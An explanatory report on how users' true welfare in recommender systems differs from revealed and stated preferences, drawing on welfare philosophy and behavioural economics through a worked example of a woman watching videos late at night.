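# Users' true welfare in recommender systems, and how it differs from revealed and stated preferences

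## What "true welfare" could mean for the user of a recommender

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for a particular user. Social media feeds, streaming services, news apps and online shops all use them. Operators usually train these systems to rank for engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies and time spent. Some operators also ask users questions, but neither the behaviour nor the answers settle whether the system improves users' welfare. Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes what is good for someone from what is morally good. A gift to charity may be morally good, but that doesn't settle whether it was good for the giver.

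On a welfarist account, how good a recommender is depends on its effects on people's welfare. Such an account therefore needs a view of what welfare is, and the available views differ even on how good an ordinary evening was for someone.

### From behaviour to a ranking

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) gives a simplified account of the similar sequence most large recommenders follow. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, crude filter then cuts a pool of possibly billions of items down to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower model scores each candidate, and the system selects those with the highest scores. Many systems then reorder the list, for instance to keep one topic from filling the screen.

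The scoring step is where behaviour becomes a judgement about what to show. X (2026) documents this step for its "For You" feed. A neural network takes in the user's history of likes, replies and shares and predicts, for each candidate post, the probability of fifteen actions, among them liking, replying, lingering, following the author, pressing "not interested" and reporting the post. The score is a weighted sum:

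score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Likes and reposts carry positive weights, blocks and reports negative ones. Twitter, as X then was, had already published a formula of this kind, the first from a major social platform according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

The weights given to each behaviour can decide which post ranks higher. Suppose a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a report −100. A post with a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a report scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.19. Another, with chances of 4%, 3% and 0.05%, scores 0.04 + 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.29 and ranks higher, although it is less likely to be liked and five times as likely to be reported. The operator can check the probabilities against the log of what users later do, but can't check the weights that way,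 because they are decisions about which behaviour counts as a good result.

Economists call a preference inferred from a person's choices or behavior a revealed preference. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) point out in *Like It or Not* that the usual justification for recommenders relies on such preferences, since the system is said to benefit users by estimating what they prefer and supplying it. This requires inferring that a user preferred what she watched, and then that what she preferred was good for her, and either inference can be wrong. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) gives an example: two people who visit the same places may weigh the journey against the enjoyment very differently, so identical records can hide different outcomes. The paper proposes that the recommender withhold a suggestion that could well leave the traveller worse off, or offer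 a safer one.

### One evening, several verdicts

Suppose a user opens a video app at 11 pm, intending to watch one video, but watches fourteen and stops at 1 am. Her alarm is set for 7 am. Nobody forced her to keep watching, and none of the videos was harmful in itself. Was the evening good for her?

Going by her choices, yes. Thirteen times a video ended and she could have closed the app, and thirteen times she stayed. A system that learns from this log will line up another such evening. (Even on its own terms the inference needs care. She chose thirteen times between one more video and bed. She never chose between two hours of videos and bed.)

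A stated preference is one that a person reports when asked, and the answer depends a good deal on how and when they are asked. A woman asked "Did you like this video?" at 11.40 would probably say yes. Facebook has asked its users whether individual posts were "worth their time", and if she were asked that at 12.50 about much the same material, she might say no. Stray and colleagues note that wording and context affect survey answers, and that some respondents give the answer that others would approve of.

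Her informed preference is what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. At 11 pm, those facts include that she will watch fourteen videos instead of one and sleep for less than six hours. Knowing this, she might have left the app closed. But her informed preference could also be to stay up, for example if a colleague has just cancelled her morning meeting and she has not seen the message.

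An ideal preference, in the sense used here, is what a person says she would ideally like to choose, as opposed to what she usually chooses. It takes no new facts. She may know perfectly well how these evenings go and still say that ideally she would watch one video and sleep. (Philosophers and economists often keep the word "ideal" for the preferences of someone with complete information and unlimited powers of reasoning, a much more demanding idea.)

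A user may also have higher-order preferences, which are preferences about her own preferences. Suppose that six of the fourteen videos were celebrity gossip, which she enjoys but wishes she didn't. Ashton and Franklin (2022) class this as a guilty pleasure, and their scheme also includes the opposite case, in which someone dislikes something but wishes she liked it. She might feel this way about opera, for example. Her viewing record would show plenty of gossip and no opera, but it wouldn't show that she wishes her tastes were different.

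The next morning, she may look back on the night as a waste, or she may remember one splendid film and think well of the whole thing. What she remembers can differ from her experienced utility, which is the moment-by-moment quality of an experience, summed over its duration. Jeremy Bentham had an early version of this idea, measuring pleasures by their intensity and how long they last. Suppose, for illustration, that the videos give her 3 points of enjoyment an hour for two hours, making 6 points, and that sleep counts as zero. If tiredness then takes away one point an hour over a ten-hour day, she ends 4 points below where an early night would have left her; if it takes away half a point an hour, she ends 1 point above. The result depends on how far into the next day one keeps counting, and an app that measures only the session will record the 6 points of enjoyment but not the tiredness.

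All these standards depend on her wishes, reports or feelings. On an objective-list view, by contrast, certain things make a life better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. Health, knowledge and friendship are common examples, so lost sleep counts against the evening even if she never minds it. Two hours of Portuguese lessons would count for more than two hours of gossip, and it would matter a lot whether the videos replaced sleep, a phone call to a friend or just more television.

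### What welfare is, and what is a sign of it

This report divides those standards into criteria, which are possible accounts of what makes a life go well, and proxies, which are only measurable signs that a life is going well.

Philosophers commonly sort the candidate criteria for welfare into three families, following Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Welfare depends on the quality of experience in hedonist or mental-state theories, on whether people get what they want in desire or preference theories, and on goods that count regardless of a person's attitude to them in objective list theories. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against this division and proposes a broader one, but the three families are enough to classify the parts of the 11 pm example. Experienced utility belongs to the first family, the informed preference belongs to the second, and sleep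 and friendship belong to the third.

Preference theories of welfare use "satisfaction" in a different sense from platforms' "user satisfaction" surveys. On these theories, a preference is satisfied when the state of affairs the person prefers comes about, whether or not she feels anything (Fumagalli 2025, *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*). A user satisfaction survey measures a feeling or a verdict, so a company could score well on the survey while failing to satisfy its users' preferences, or the reverse.

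Preferences can also be evidence of welfare without constituting it. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, reject the theory that welfare is preference satisfaction, since people sometimes prefer things for the sake of others and sometimes prefer what is worse for them because they have the facts wrong. They still treat preferences as an indicator of welfare if the person is concerned with her own interests and is a reasonably good judge of what will serve them. Someone who spends ten minutes at the weekend picking a documentary on a video app probably meets both conditions. At 12.20 am, with the next video already starting, it is doubtful that the woman is judging her interests at all, and if she is not, her staying is poor evidence of her welfare on any theory of welfare.

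Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, objected that this move does not yet fully solve the problem. It is difficult to stay neutral about theories of welfare when judging how reliable an indicator is, because one has to compare the indicator with welfare itself, or at least with other indicators one trusts more, and that already requires some view of what welfare is.

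The same measurement can be treated as part of welfare itself or as a sign of it, and the difference matters once someone optimises it. Suppose the operator of the video app finds that ending a session with a warm, uplifting clip makes users think better of the whole evening the next morning, with everything else unchanged. If welfare consists in next-morning approval, the clip has made these people better off. If approval is only a sign that the evening went well, the operator has made that sign less reliable and given users at most the pleasure of one clip. Stray and colleagues take most metrics to be proxies and connect the danger with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure changes its meaning once people use it to make decisions that matter. They define engagement as behaviour thought to correlate with value "to the user, the platform, or other stakeholders", so time spent could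 be an excellent proxy for advertising revenue and a bad one for anything the viewer cares about.

### Thinking it over and looking back

Critics of engagement often appeal to what users would approve of "on reflection" or "in hindsight", treating the two as equivalent. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) quotes a definition from Anthony Jameson and co-authors, who count a decision as having turned out well if the person who made it approves of it in retrospect, or would approve of it after gaining the most relevant knowledge and experience. This definition combines when the person judges the decision with how well informed that judgement is.

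Reflective endorsement is approval of a choice, desire or outcome after deliberation, and it can come before the event or after it. Retrospective endorsement is approval given after the event, with or without much thought. The two vary independently, as the same evening shows:

| | Before the videos | After the videos |
|---|---|---|
| **With deliberation** | On Wednesday she works out how much sleep she needs and plans one video for Thursday | On Friday she goes through the evening and asks whether she would want it again |
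| **Without deliberation** | At 11 pm she feels like watching something and opens the app | At 1 am she taps a thumbs-up on the last video and drops the phone |

A platform that wants "the user's considered view" could sample any of these, and the thumbs-up is by far the easiest to collect. It is given after the fact but with hardly any reflection. Wednesday's plan was deliberate, but she made it without knowing what the evening would be like. Only on Friday does she know that, but by then the videos have affected her, perhaps including her standards, and she can only imagine the early night she missed.

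### How researchers came to doubt behaviour

Early recommenders typically relied on ratings that users entered by hand. By 2016 the field had moved so far towards recorded behaviour that Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016), in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, described its approach as behaviourism, a term from psychology. They observed that developers preferred clicks and purchases to ratings, evaluated systems with A/B tests (which compare activity between two groups of users given different versions) where they might have used surveys, and ignored users' stated preferences when these conflicted with their behaviour.

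Ekstrand and Willemsen accepted that behavioural data is plentiful and predicts future behaviour very well. They cited Xavier Amatriain, who had concluded from his experience at Netflix and elsewhere that implicit signals beat explicit ones "almost always". But they questioned whether predicting behaviour well means serving users well. Neil Hunt had raised this problem in a 2014 conference keynote, where he said that Netflix's key metric, people watching films, cannot distinguish viewers who get value from the service from those who are addicted to it.

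They wrote that a user who says one thing and does another may not understand what she truly desires, in which case the system should ignore her words and follow her behaviour. Or she may be dissatisfied with her behaviour and wish to change it, in which case a system that follows it makes it harder to change. For the woman with the videos, these two readings call for opposite recommendations, and the log is equally consistent with both. Another possibility is that she tells a survey she wants early nights because it is the respectable thing to want.

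Their own answer was to give users a say at more points: when designers plan the system, when someone picks the algorithm, while the system runs, and when researchers evaluate it. They thought this was necessary when a person wants to change, for example to eat better or save energy. They describe an energy-saving recommender that orders measures by difficulty, so that switching off the lights comes before buying an efficient washing machine, and suggests steps the person can manage. In that case, the person has already chosen the goal. The wider hope that recommenders might support users' "better selves" is harder to act on, because someone has to decide which self is better.

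Lyngs and colleagues explore that difficulty in a comedy about Gamaface, a fictional company whose software guides three billion people through every hour of the day. Its executives meet to choose a single metric that shows whether users get what they really want. Randy, a libertarian, proposes measuring engagement and occasionally asking users to rate, from 1 to 10, how far they are now doing what they most want to do, given their options. He reasons that an addict would give a low number. Harald, who studies users, objects that people often regret what they wanted at the time. He would minimise the regret they feel when they look back carefully over a timeline of their activities. Nichola, the ethicist, trusts neither approach, because people who regret their choices might have regretted the alternative more, and those without regrets may not know what they missed. She would draw on wisdom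 from outside the individual, either by learning from similar users with more experience of life or by steering people towards a good life as described by a philosophy or religion of their choice.

Any welfarist has to answer Randy's reply to Harald, that it is disrespectful to override what a person wants now for the sake of desires somebody has inferred on her behalf. The reply has less force against Nichola's point that someone may herself wish to read more poetry yet keep finding herself watching cat videos. Randy answers that people must live with their failures to match their ideals, which concedes that they have ideals their choices don't match. Edelman takes a position between the two camps, holding that people know best and that their values are wise, but that revealed preferences don't settle what those values are.

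The chief executive ends the meeting without a decision. Lyngs and colleagues find few decisive arguments for any one metric, though they insist that some, such as counting clicks or minutes, are clearly worse than others. They would let users choose how a system infers their preferences. This answers the charge of paternalism fairly well, but the original question remains, because the choice of method is one more choice to interpret. The woman could pick Harald's system on a Sunday afternoon and switch to Randy's at 11 pm.

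In March 2022 Luke Thorburn, Jonathan Stray and Pri Bengani published an essay for a general audience about the word "preference". A notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), summarises their thesis: we cannot learn what people want, or what is best for them, by watching their choices. The usual justification for recommenders depends on inferring both from choices. Four years later Khosrowi and Beck still found no coherent account in the research of how choice, preference and welfare relate. Most of that research, they argue, refers vaguely to economic theories that decades of work in philosophy and the behavioural sciences have since contradicted.

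## What a person would want with full information and reflection

Someone who mistakes a glass of bleach for water wants to drink it, but doing so would not be good for her. Philosophers who hold that welfare consists in satisfied preferences usually correct for such mistakes by counting what she would want if she knew the facts and thought clearly. The idea dates back at least to 1874, when Henry Sidgwick considered defining a man's future good as what he would desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of each course open to him. Later writers disagreed about what needs correcting and whose desires should count after the correction.

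### Correcting the preference

The economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which her behaviour shows, from her true preferences (*Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, reprinted in Sen and Williams, 1982, *Utilitarianism and beyond*). Manifest preferences may rest on false beliefs, sloppy reasoning or an emotion that gets in the way of choosing well. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew every relevant fact, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the best frame of mind for rational choice.

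Harsanyi wanted to keep what he called preference autonomy, the principle that only a person's own wants and preferences can be the final standard of what is good for her. But people sensibly say that someone wants a thing that is bad for her. He took this to mean that what she is now trying to get conflicts with her own preferences at some deeper level.

Harsanyi's later paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, which does nothing for his type of the disease. Medicine A would work best, and Ron's informed preference is for A because he would choose it if he knew the medical facts. The woman who opens the video app at 11 pm expecting to watch one video makes a milder mistake of the same sort.

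Drug addiction is a harder case because an addict may already know all the facts, including that the drug may ruin his health and family life, but he also enjoys it and dreads withdrawal. Harsanyi accepts whatever the addict concludes after careful thought, whether to quit or continue, and treats a request for medical help as a sign that the wish to stop is genuine. He expected most dying patients to prefer to stay on their painkillers, but noted that Freud refused strong ones in his last illness so that he could think clearly. People who know the same facts can therefore have different informed preferences.

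Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) describes a procedure for testing desires, which he called "cognitive psychotherapy". A person brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the moments when they bear on what she wants. She gets only facts and logic, with no praise or scolding. Brandt considered a desire irrational if it could not survive this process. He asked for repetition because he thought that people acquire many desires by conditioning, and that hearing a fact once does little to undo a habit. A woman who stays up watching videos, for example, would have to picture the fourteenth video and the next morning's alarm each time she reached for her phone. If her desire for another video faded, it would fail the test.

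Learning more can also end a desire without showing that it was mistaken. Someone who likes videos of magic tricks might lose interest after seeing a hundred times how the tricks work, but that would not mean she had been wrong to enjoy them. Thrillers raise a similar problem for Harsanyi. A viewer with full information would know how they all end and would not want to watch any of them, but that is no reason for the actual viewer to give them up. A perfectly rational woman would also have no reason to avoid the app at 11 pm, because she would watch her one video and go to bed.

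Philosophers call this the conditional fallacy. A definition commits it by appealing to what someone would want in imagined conditions when those conditions themselves change what is good for her. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) examines the best-known attempt to escape it, from Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986). Railton imagines A+, a version of an actual person, A, with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of A's body, psychology, history and circumstances. He then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position. A+ needs no more information himself, but he can still want A to keep learning, and he can allow for A's weaknesses. The woman's informed self, knowing how "just one" usually ends, might want her to leave the phone in the kitchen.

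Railton's example is Lonnie, who is travelling abroad, feels wretched and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed counterpart, can see that he is dehydrated, that milk would make his stomach worse and that clear liquids would soon help, even a little with his homesickness. So Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want the liquids, even though Lonnie finds them distasteful. But according to Railton, the liquids are good for Lonnie because of the facts about his constitution and circumstances that Lonnie-Plus relies on, and Lonnie-Plus's wish only reflects an interest that Lonnie already has.

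### Endorsing one's own desires

Another sense of "reflective" comes mainly from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt was writing about free will and what makes someone a person, not about welfare. He focused on one kind of higher-order desire, the wish to be moved to act by a particular desire. An unwilling addict takes the drug but wishes he were moved by his desire to abstain, while a willing addict is glad to be moved by his craving. Frankfurt also described a "wanton", who has desires but doesn't care which of them he acts on.

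Harsanyi described a similar conflict in more economic terms, using the example of Jack, a heavy smoker who decides to quit but keeps smoking. Jack's desire to smoke is stronger in the sense that it determines what he does, and he perhaps also feels it more intensely. Yet he would prefer to satisfy his desire to quit, and a log of his behaviour would not record that preference.

Frankfurt's kind of reflection requires no new facts, and a person who knows everything relevant can still fail to endorse her informed preference. Suppose the woman watches her celebrity gossip at lunch, where it doesn't cut into her sleep. It relaxes her and gives her something to talk about with her sister. She knows all this and, after careful thought, still prefers gossip to anything else she could do with that half hour. But she dislikes being someone who enjoys gossip and wishes she didn't enjoy it. Watching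 gossip passes Harsanyi's test, but she doesn't endorse her desire for it in Frankfurt's sense. Harsanyi could count her wish for different tastes among her informed preferences, but her other preferences might well outweigh it.

A person can also fully endorse a desire that better information would remove. A man may be proud of sleeping four hours a night, and endorse the desire that keeps him up, because he wrongly believes that successful people need no more sleep. He would lose that desire if he learned the truth.

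Gary Watson asked in 1975 why a desire should have special authority just because it is about another desire. The woman's disapproval of gossip may be no more than snobbery, or something her mother used to say, and she could ask whether she wants to have that attitude. Frankfurt held that a person can end this series of questions by committing decisively to one of her desires. This may explain how she makes a desire her own, but people also commit wholeheartedly to bad ideas, so it does much less to show that acting on the desire is good for her.

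### Comparing whole lives

An imaginary adviser could easily know enough to judge what would be best for a person on one evening, but judging a whole life is harder. To say which of the lives open to her would be best for her, the adviser must know what each would be like from the inside. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel doubted that a single mind could do this. His reasons, as summarised in a post on the forum LessWrong co-written by crazy88, are that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one may leave a person unable to experience another without prejudice. For example, a woman who had spent forty contented years in a convent could hardly try running a nightclub without prejudice.

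Sobel considered letting the adviser live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. He thought that suddenly remembering a life might be too different from living it for her to judge it properly, and that the process might drive her mad. Even if she stayed sane, she might compare an ordinary person's life with her own perfected state and decide that the ordinary person would be better off dead. A person's outlook also changes over time, so her informed self at twenty and her informed self at sixty may give conflicting advice.

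Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that the idea of a fully informed adviser may not be coherent. In his review of her article, Norlin (1995) explains that choosing licorice ice cream over peach leaves a person's tastes unchanged, but choosing between a life of sympathy for others and one of determined obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to develop. Normally, only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate either life. An adviser who could appreciate both would be too changeable to have a character of her own on which to base a preference.

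Norlin replies that this shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He also suggests limiting "full information" to everything this particular person is capable of knowing, which would leave the theory much the same without requiring anyone to live every life. Harsanyi addresses the conflict between earlier and later selves by counting only the person's present informed preferences, not past or future ones. This settles whose advice to take, but it seems hard on the woman at her desk on Friday, whose preferences then would not count.

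The post that crazy88 co-wrote discusses a different reply, taken from work on how a machine could learn what people value. One would simulate several informed versions of the person, each with a different history, and let them vote and trade with each other. No version would then have to live more than one life, but none could compare its own life with all the others. The post accepts that this could rule out the proposal as a definition of what is good for someone, but perhaps not as a method of finding out what is good for them.

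The objection matters little for the evening with the videos, because the adviser has to compare two hours of videos with an early night, and the woman has had plenty of both. It matters more for choices that change the person making them, and using a recommender for years may be one of these.

### Whether the informed self has any authority

Even if the adviser is possible, Rosati's other complaint was that the actual person may have no reason to care what the adviser wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself would order the chocolate pie. Rosati's own example is more serious. To understand how much it hurts people when a friend freely points out their faults, the adviser must be able to empathise with them. If the actual person has no empathy, the adviser will care about things that she doesn't. Railton's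 wording helps somewhat, because A+ gives advice for someone with A's tastes and circumstances. But the advice still depends on what A+ wants, which is shaped by whatever sympathies his knowledge has given him.

Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, gives an example about learning. If she knew everything that is publicly available, she might have no desire left to read and would always prefer to do something else. That would tell nobody what is in her interest now, while there is still much she doesn't know. Her repair is to count a hypothetical preference only if the person could reach it by sound, well-informed reasoning from what she already cares about, without swapping her basic ends for others. The woman cares about good films and about being awake at work, so with accurate information about her evenings she could reason her way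 to an early night. She could not reason her way to Portuguese grammar if it has nothing to do with anything she wants. (Some economists doubt that such reasoning would lead to consistent preferences at all, which is a separate objection.)

*On the limits of idealized values* reaches a similarly modest conclusion. People can make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and they can decide how much weight to give the attitudes of various imagined selves, but the essay questions whether any idealised self provides a privileged standard. Beaulieu is more hopeful in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*. Rosati had objected that full-information theories identify a person with her current motives, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu replies that those ideals are among her motives. On that view, the woman's adviser must take into account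 her wish to care less about gossip.

These repairs keep the adviser close to the actual person, so they also keep the goals that her upbringing gave her. Sen and Williams point out that someone living under severe oppression may not dare to desire freedom, or may never have learned to want it. Even if she reasons carefully from the few things she does want, she may never come to want freedom. Brandt's test has the same weakness, because it counts a desire from childhood as rational if it is too deep for facts to change. Harsanyi himself traced the attitudes behind people's reasoned preferences to temperament, experience and social influence.

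Reflection may also bias a person toward choices that are easy to justify in words. When she thinks hard about her evening, she can justify eight hours of sleep more easily than an hour of silly videos, even if she badly needed that hour.

If the theorist gives the adviser a better upbringing or a richer set of initial desires, the theorist has to decide which upbringing or desires are better, and the standard no longer comes from the person herself. No version from Harsanyi's onward fully avoids this problem. These versions are most convincing when the person is mistaken about means, as with Ron's medicine or the expected length of an evening, and least convincing when she is mistaken about what to care about.

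### Theories that do without idealisation

In *The Problem of Defective Desires* (2005), Chris Heathwood defends a preference theory that counts people's actual desires, provided that they want the thing for its own sake. He thinks such a theory doesn't need to consider what people would want if they were fully informed. Ron wants medicine B only as a way to get well, and B won't help. If someone wants a harmful thing for its own sake, getting it is good for her in that respect but can be bad for her overall, because it frustrates many of her other desires. The woman gets the next video each time she wants it, but she spends Friday wanting to feel awake and failing to. If Friday's frustrations outweigh the night's satisfactions, we can conclude that the evening was bad for her without asking what she would want if she knew everything.

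This view explains most of what seems wrong with the evening and avoids all the problems with imaginary advisers. It works less well for people who have learned to want very little, since they may get everything they want and still be badly off. It also implies that people get some benefit from satisfying a desire that an app has just created.

Hedonists leave out desires and count only how good or bad a person's experiences are. Their best argument is that something can hardly improve a person's life if it never affects how her life feels. In an example from Derek Parfit, you meet a sick stranger and hope that she recovers. Years later she does, but you never hear of it. A simple preference theory implies that her recovery has made your life better, which is hard to believe.

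Harsanyi objected that people want real love and real success, and would not settle for an illusion even if they could never tell the difference. He added that they make sacrifices for their children mainly for the children's sake. A hedonist can agree that people want these things but deny that this settles what is good for them, since a parent who willingly makes a sacrifice may still end up worse off. A hedonist would judge the evening with the videos by whether Friday's tiredness outweighs the enjoyment, and would count the woman's disapproval of gossip only if it makes her feel bad.

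The people who pose a problem for Heathwood's view also support the case for an objective list. If someone has been brought up to expect no education and no friends outside the family, it is natural to say that her life lacks something, whatever she wants and however content she is. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon added that people desire friendship because they understand that it is good for them, and that their desire is not what makes it good. Harsanyi answered that friendship would have no intrinsic value for solitary creatures who neither wanted company nor enjoyed it. He thought that the usual items are on the list because nearly all human beings desire them. Defenders of the list can grant that human goods depend on human nature, but it doesn't follow that those goods depend on what a particular person happens to want.

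On an objective list theory of welfare, one excellent film might make up for some of the lost sleep, but the list has no weights, so someone has to decide how much sleep the film offsets. If the app's operator decides, it overrules its users, which the principle of preference autonomy was meant to prevent.

L. W. Sumner argues in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) that welfare is authentic happiness. His account is meant to respect the person's own point of view without accepting whatever she happens to feel. A person is happy when she feels good about her life and judges it to be going well by her own standards. Her happiness is authentic if it is informed and autonomous. Information matters only if it would change her response. A wife who is happy because she doesn't know of her husband's affairs is not authentically happy if the truth would upset her, but her ignorance doesn't matter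 if she wouldn't care. A person's happiness is autonomous only if her standards don't come from manipulation or oppressive conditioning.

On Sumner's theory, whether the evening harmed the woman depends on how she sees it as part of her life. If she knows on Friday why she is tired and is still content with how she lives, the evening did her no great harm, unless the app itself has lowered her standards. The theory handles both the deceived and the downtrodden, which is an advantage over the others. But it needs an account of which influences on a person's standards undermine her autonomy, and this raises the question of the right upbringing again. Plant (2025), in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, argues that theories that equate well-being with life satisfaction are really desire theories, in which the desires that count concern one's life as a whole. If so, the part of Sumner's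 theory that rests on how a person judges her life is a preference theory, like Harsanyi's.

### Considered preferences in a recommender

*Large Language Models ... Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) adapts this idea to recommenders. It uses the term "considered preferences", meaning what people would choose with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. Requiring adequate rather than full information avoids most of the difficulties Sobel raises, though someone has to decide how much is adequate.

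The condition about options fits recommenders well, because users can choose only from what they notice. Harsanyi makes a similar point about a man who drinks coffee every morning. The man has good reason to, since he has always enjoyed it, but he has tried too few other drinks for his habit to show that coffee is the best one for him. Harsanyi adds that missing the best option seldom matters much, and that a fixed habit saves the trouble of deciding. Much of what people watch is probably a habit of this kind, so an operator that tried to work out the considered preference behind every click would put a lot of effort into very small gains.

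Outrage is a higher-stakes case. Lazar and colleagues note that many people deplore the moral anger in online debate but still engage with posts that provoke it. These people may underestimate how much it harms them over time, have nothing better on offer, or give in to an impulse. Telling them about the harm would address the first problem, showing them something else the second, and helping them stop the third. A platform cannot tell from a click on an angry post which remedy a user needs. Some users may also enjoy heated arguments, know how it harms them, and complain because complaining is respectable.

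They propose building recommenders on large language models. The system would keep a description of the user's preferences in ordinary language, which she could read, correct and discuss with the system, along with a record of what her feed has recently contained. It would find candidate items, perhaps by searching the web, and reason about which of them suit her. The description could include higher-order preferences. The woman could write that she likes gossip, wishes she didn't, and wants none of it after 11 on a work night, which is far more than a log contains. But what she writes is still a stated preference, and if she wrongly believes that she usually watches one video, the description will contain that mistake.

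Lazar and colleagues list the objection that language models have not yet shown that they can model a person's values stably over a long period. In reply, they cite research in which preference profiles written in ordinary language predicted users' responses about as well as matrix factorisation, a standard technique that relies on patterns in many users' past responses. This result is encouraging for prediction, but it can't show that the profiles capture considered preferences, because there is no record of what people would have chosen with better information and more self-control. Harsanyi acknowledged this problem, calling informed preferences theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly.

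To act on the woman's considered preference at 11 pm, a system would need to estimate how long she is likely to stay and how the lost sleep would affect her on Friday. It would also need information about whether her morning meeting is still on, roughly what else she could do with the two hours, what she cares about most, and whether staying up would be a lapse or a change of mind.

Most of this lies outside the app, but the operator can probably predict how long she will stay better than she can. So the app could tell her, as she opens it, that on nights like this she usually watches for two hours. If she then put the phone down, that would be fairly good evidence that she had been staying up by mistake. If she kept watching, she might be doing what she wants with full knowledge of the consequences, or she might be giving in to temptation. Asking her to think it over might not settle which,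 since Railton warns that merely reflecting on preferences tends to change the ones people report. The operator would need to know what she would choose if she had more self-control than she has at that hour, and the nearest thing to evidence of that is what she says at some other time.

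## Defining welfare by choice without an inner true preference

Nobody can observe the informed self who would correct a person's choices, and economists have mostly tried to work from the choices alone. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer demand that did without pleasure or utility. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she has revealed a preference for the first. The theory requires only that her choices be consistent. Under what economists now call the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, someone who picks x when y is available never picks y when x is available.

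That is a theory of behaviour, and drawing conclusions about welfare from it requires further premises. The Stanford economist Douglas Bernheim sets out the usual three in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016): each of us is the best judge of our own well-being, our judgements come from coherent and stable preferences, and those preferences guide our choices because we choose in order to benefit ourselves. An economist who accepts all three can judge whether a woman called Norma is better off with a salad or a sandwich by finding out which she would choose. Tech Policy Press's *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design of Tech Platforms*, an essay by economists, finds the same unstated reasoning behind the technology industry's engagement metrics, such as time spent on YouTube or swipes on Tinder.

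Behavioural economists undermined the second premise by collecting cases in which people choose differently under conditions that ought not to matter, such as the order of the options or how they are described. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, defines a choice reversal as a pair of situations in which x and y are both available, and someone picks x in one and y in the other. A ranking of x and y alone cannot account for both choices.

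One response is to say that well-being depends on the situation as well as on the thing chosen. That removes the inconsistency, but it also stops choices from revealing well-being. Bernheim gives the case of a man who splits a cash prize equally with a partner because he would feel guilty keeping it all. He might be happiest if someone else imposed the unfair split and left him blameless. Offering him the chance to hand over the decision doesn't help, since he would be responsible for that too. The general form is a formula in which guilt depends on the best thing a person could have done:

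well-being = f(chosen option) − α × (virtue of the most virtuous option − virtue of the chosen option)

If α is very large, she always picks the most virtuous option and never feels guilt. Her choices then reveal what she thinks is virtuous, but her well-being depends entirely on f, which does not affect her choices. A viewer who always chooses the worthy documentary might be happier with an app that carried only comedies, but even a complete record of her choices could not show this.

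### A rule that uses only choices

Bernheim and Rangel, in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), therefore stop trying to recover what lies behind choices and define the welfare ranking directly from them. They describe a choice by two things, a menu X of options and a set of conditions d under which the person chooses. The conditions are features such as defaults, labels or timing that may affect behaviour but that the analyst regards as irrelevant to what is good for her. Writing C(X, d) for what she picks, the rule is:

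x P* y if, for every menu X that contains both x and y, and every condition d, y is not in C(X, d)

Option x is unambiguously chosen over y if a user never picks y when x is available, whatever the conditions. She need not always pick x, because she may pick a third option instead.

Suppose the woman with the video app can choose what to watch on Thursday night either at 8 am or at midnight with autoplay on.

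| On offer for Thursday night | Her choice at 8 am | Her choice at midnight with autoplay |
|---|---|---|
| A documentary or a run of clips | Documentary | Clips |
| The clips with few adverts or the same clips with many | Few adverts | Few adverts |

The rule does not rank the documentary against the clips, because she chooses each of them once. It does rank clips with few adverts above clips with many, provided that she never picks the clips with many adverts when those with few are available. By this standard, an operator who doubled the number of adverts would make her worse off, and could know this without a theory of her deeper wishes.

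Bernheim and Rangel show that, under weak assumptions, the ranking never cycles. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. If she were offered all three, she could not pick b because a is available, c because b is, or a because c is. She has to pick something, so such a cycle is impossible. Bernheim and Rangel also show that any criterion that draws finer distinctions must sometimes overrule a choice.

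Conflicting choices can still put bounds on a person's welfare. In an example of Bernheim's, someone will accept as little as $3 for an object under one set of conditions but insists on $5 under another. He concludes that owning the object is worth between $3 and $5 to her, without trying to decide which figure is the real one. Similarly, if a user would pay up to $3 a month for a feed without adverts when asked one way and up to $5 when asked another, an operator that charges her $2 a month to remove them makes her better off on either figure. At $4 a month, she is better off on one figure and worse off on the other, so her choices don't establish whether she is better off overall.

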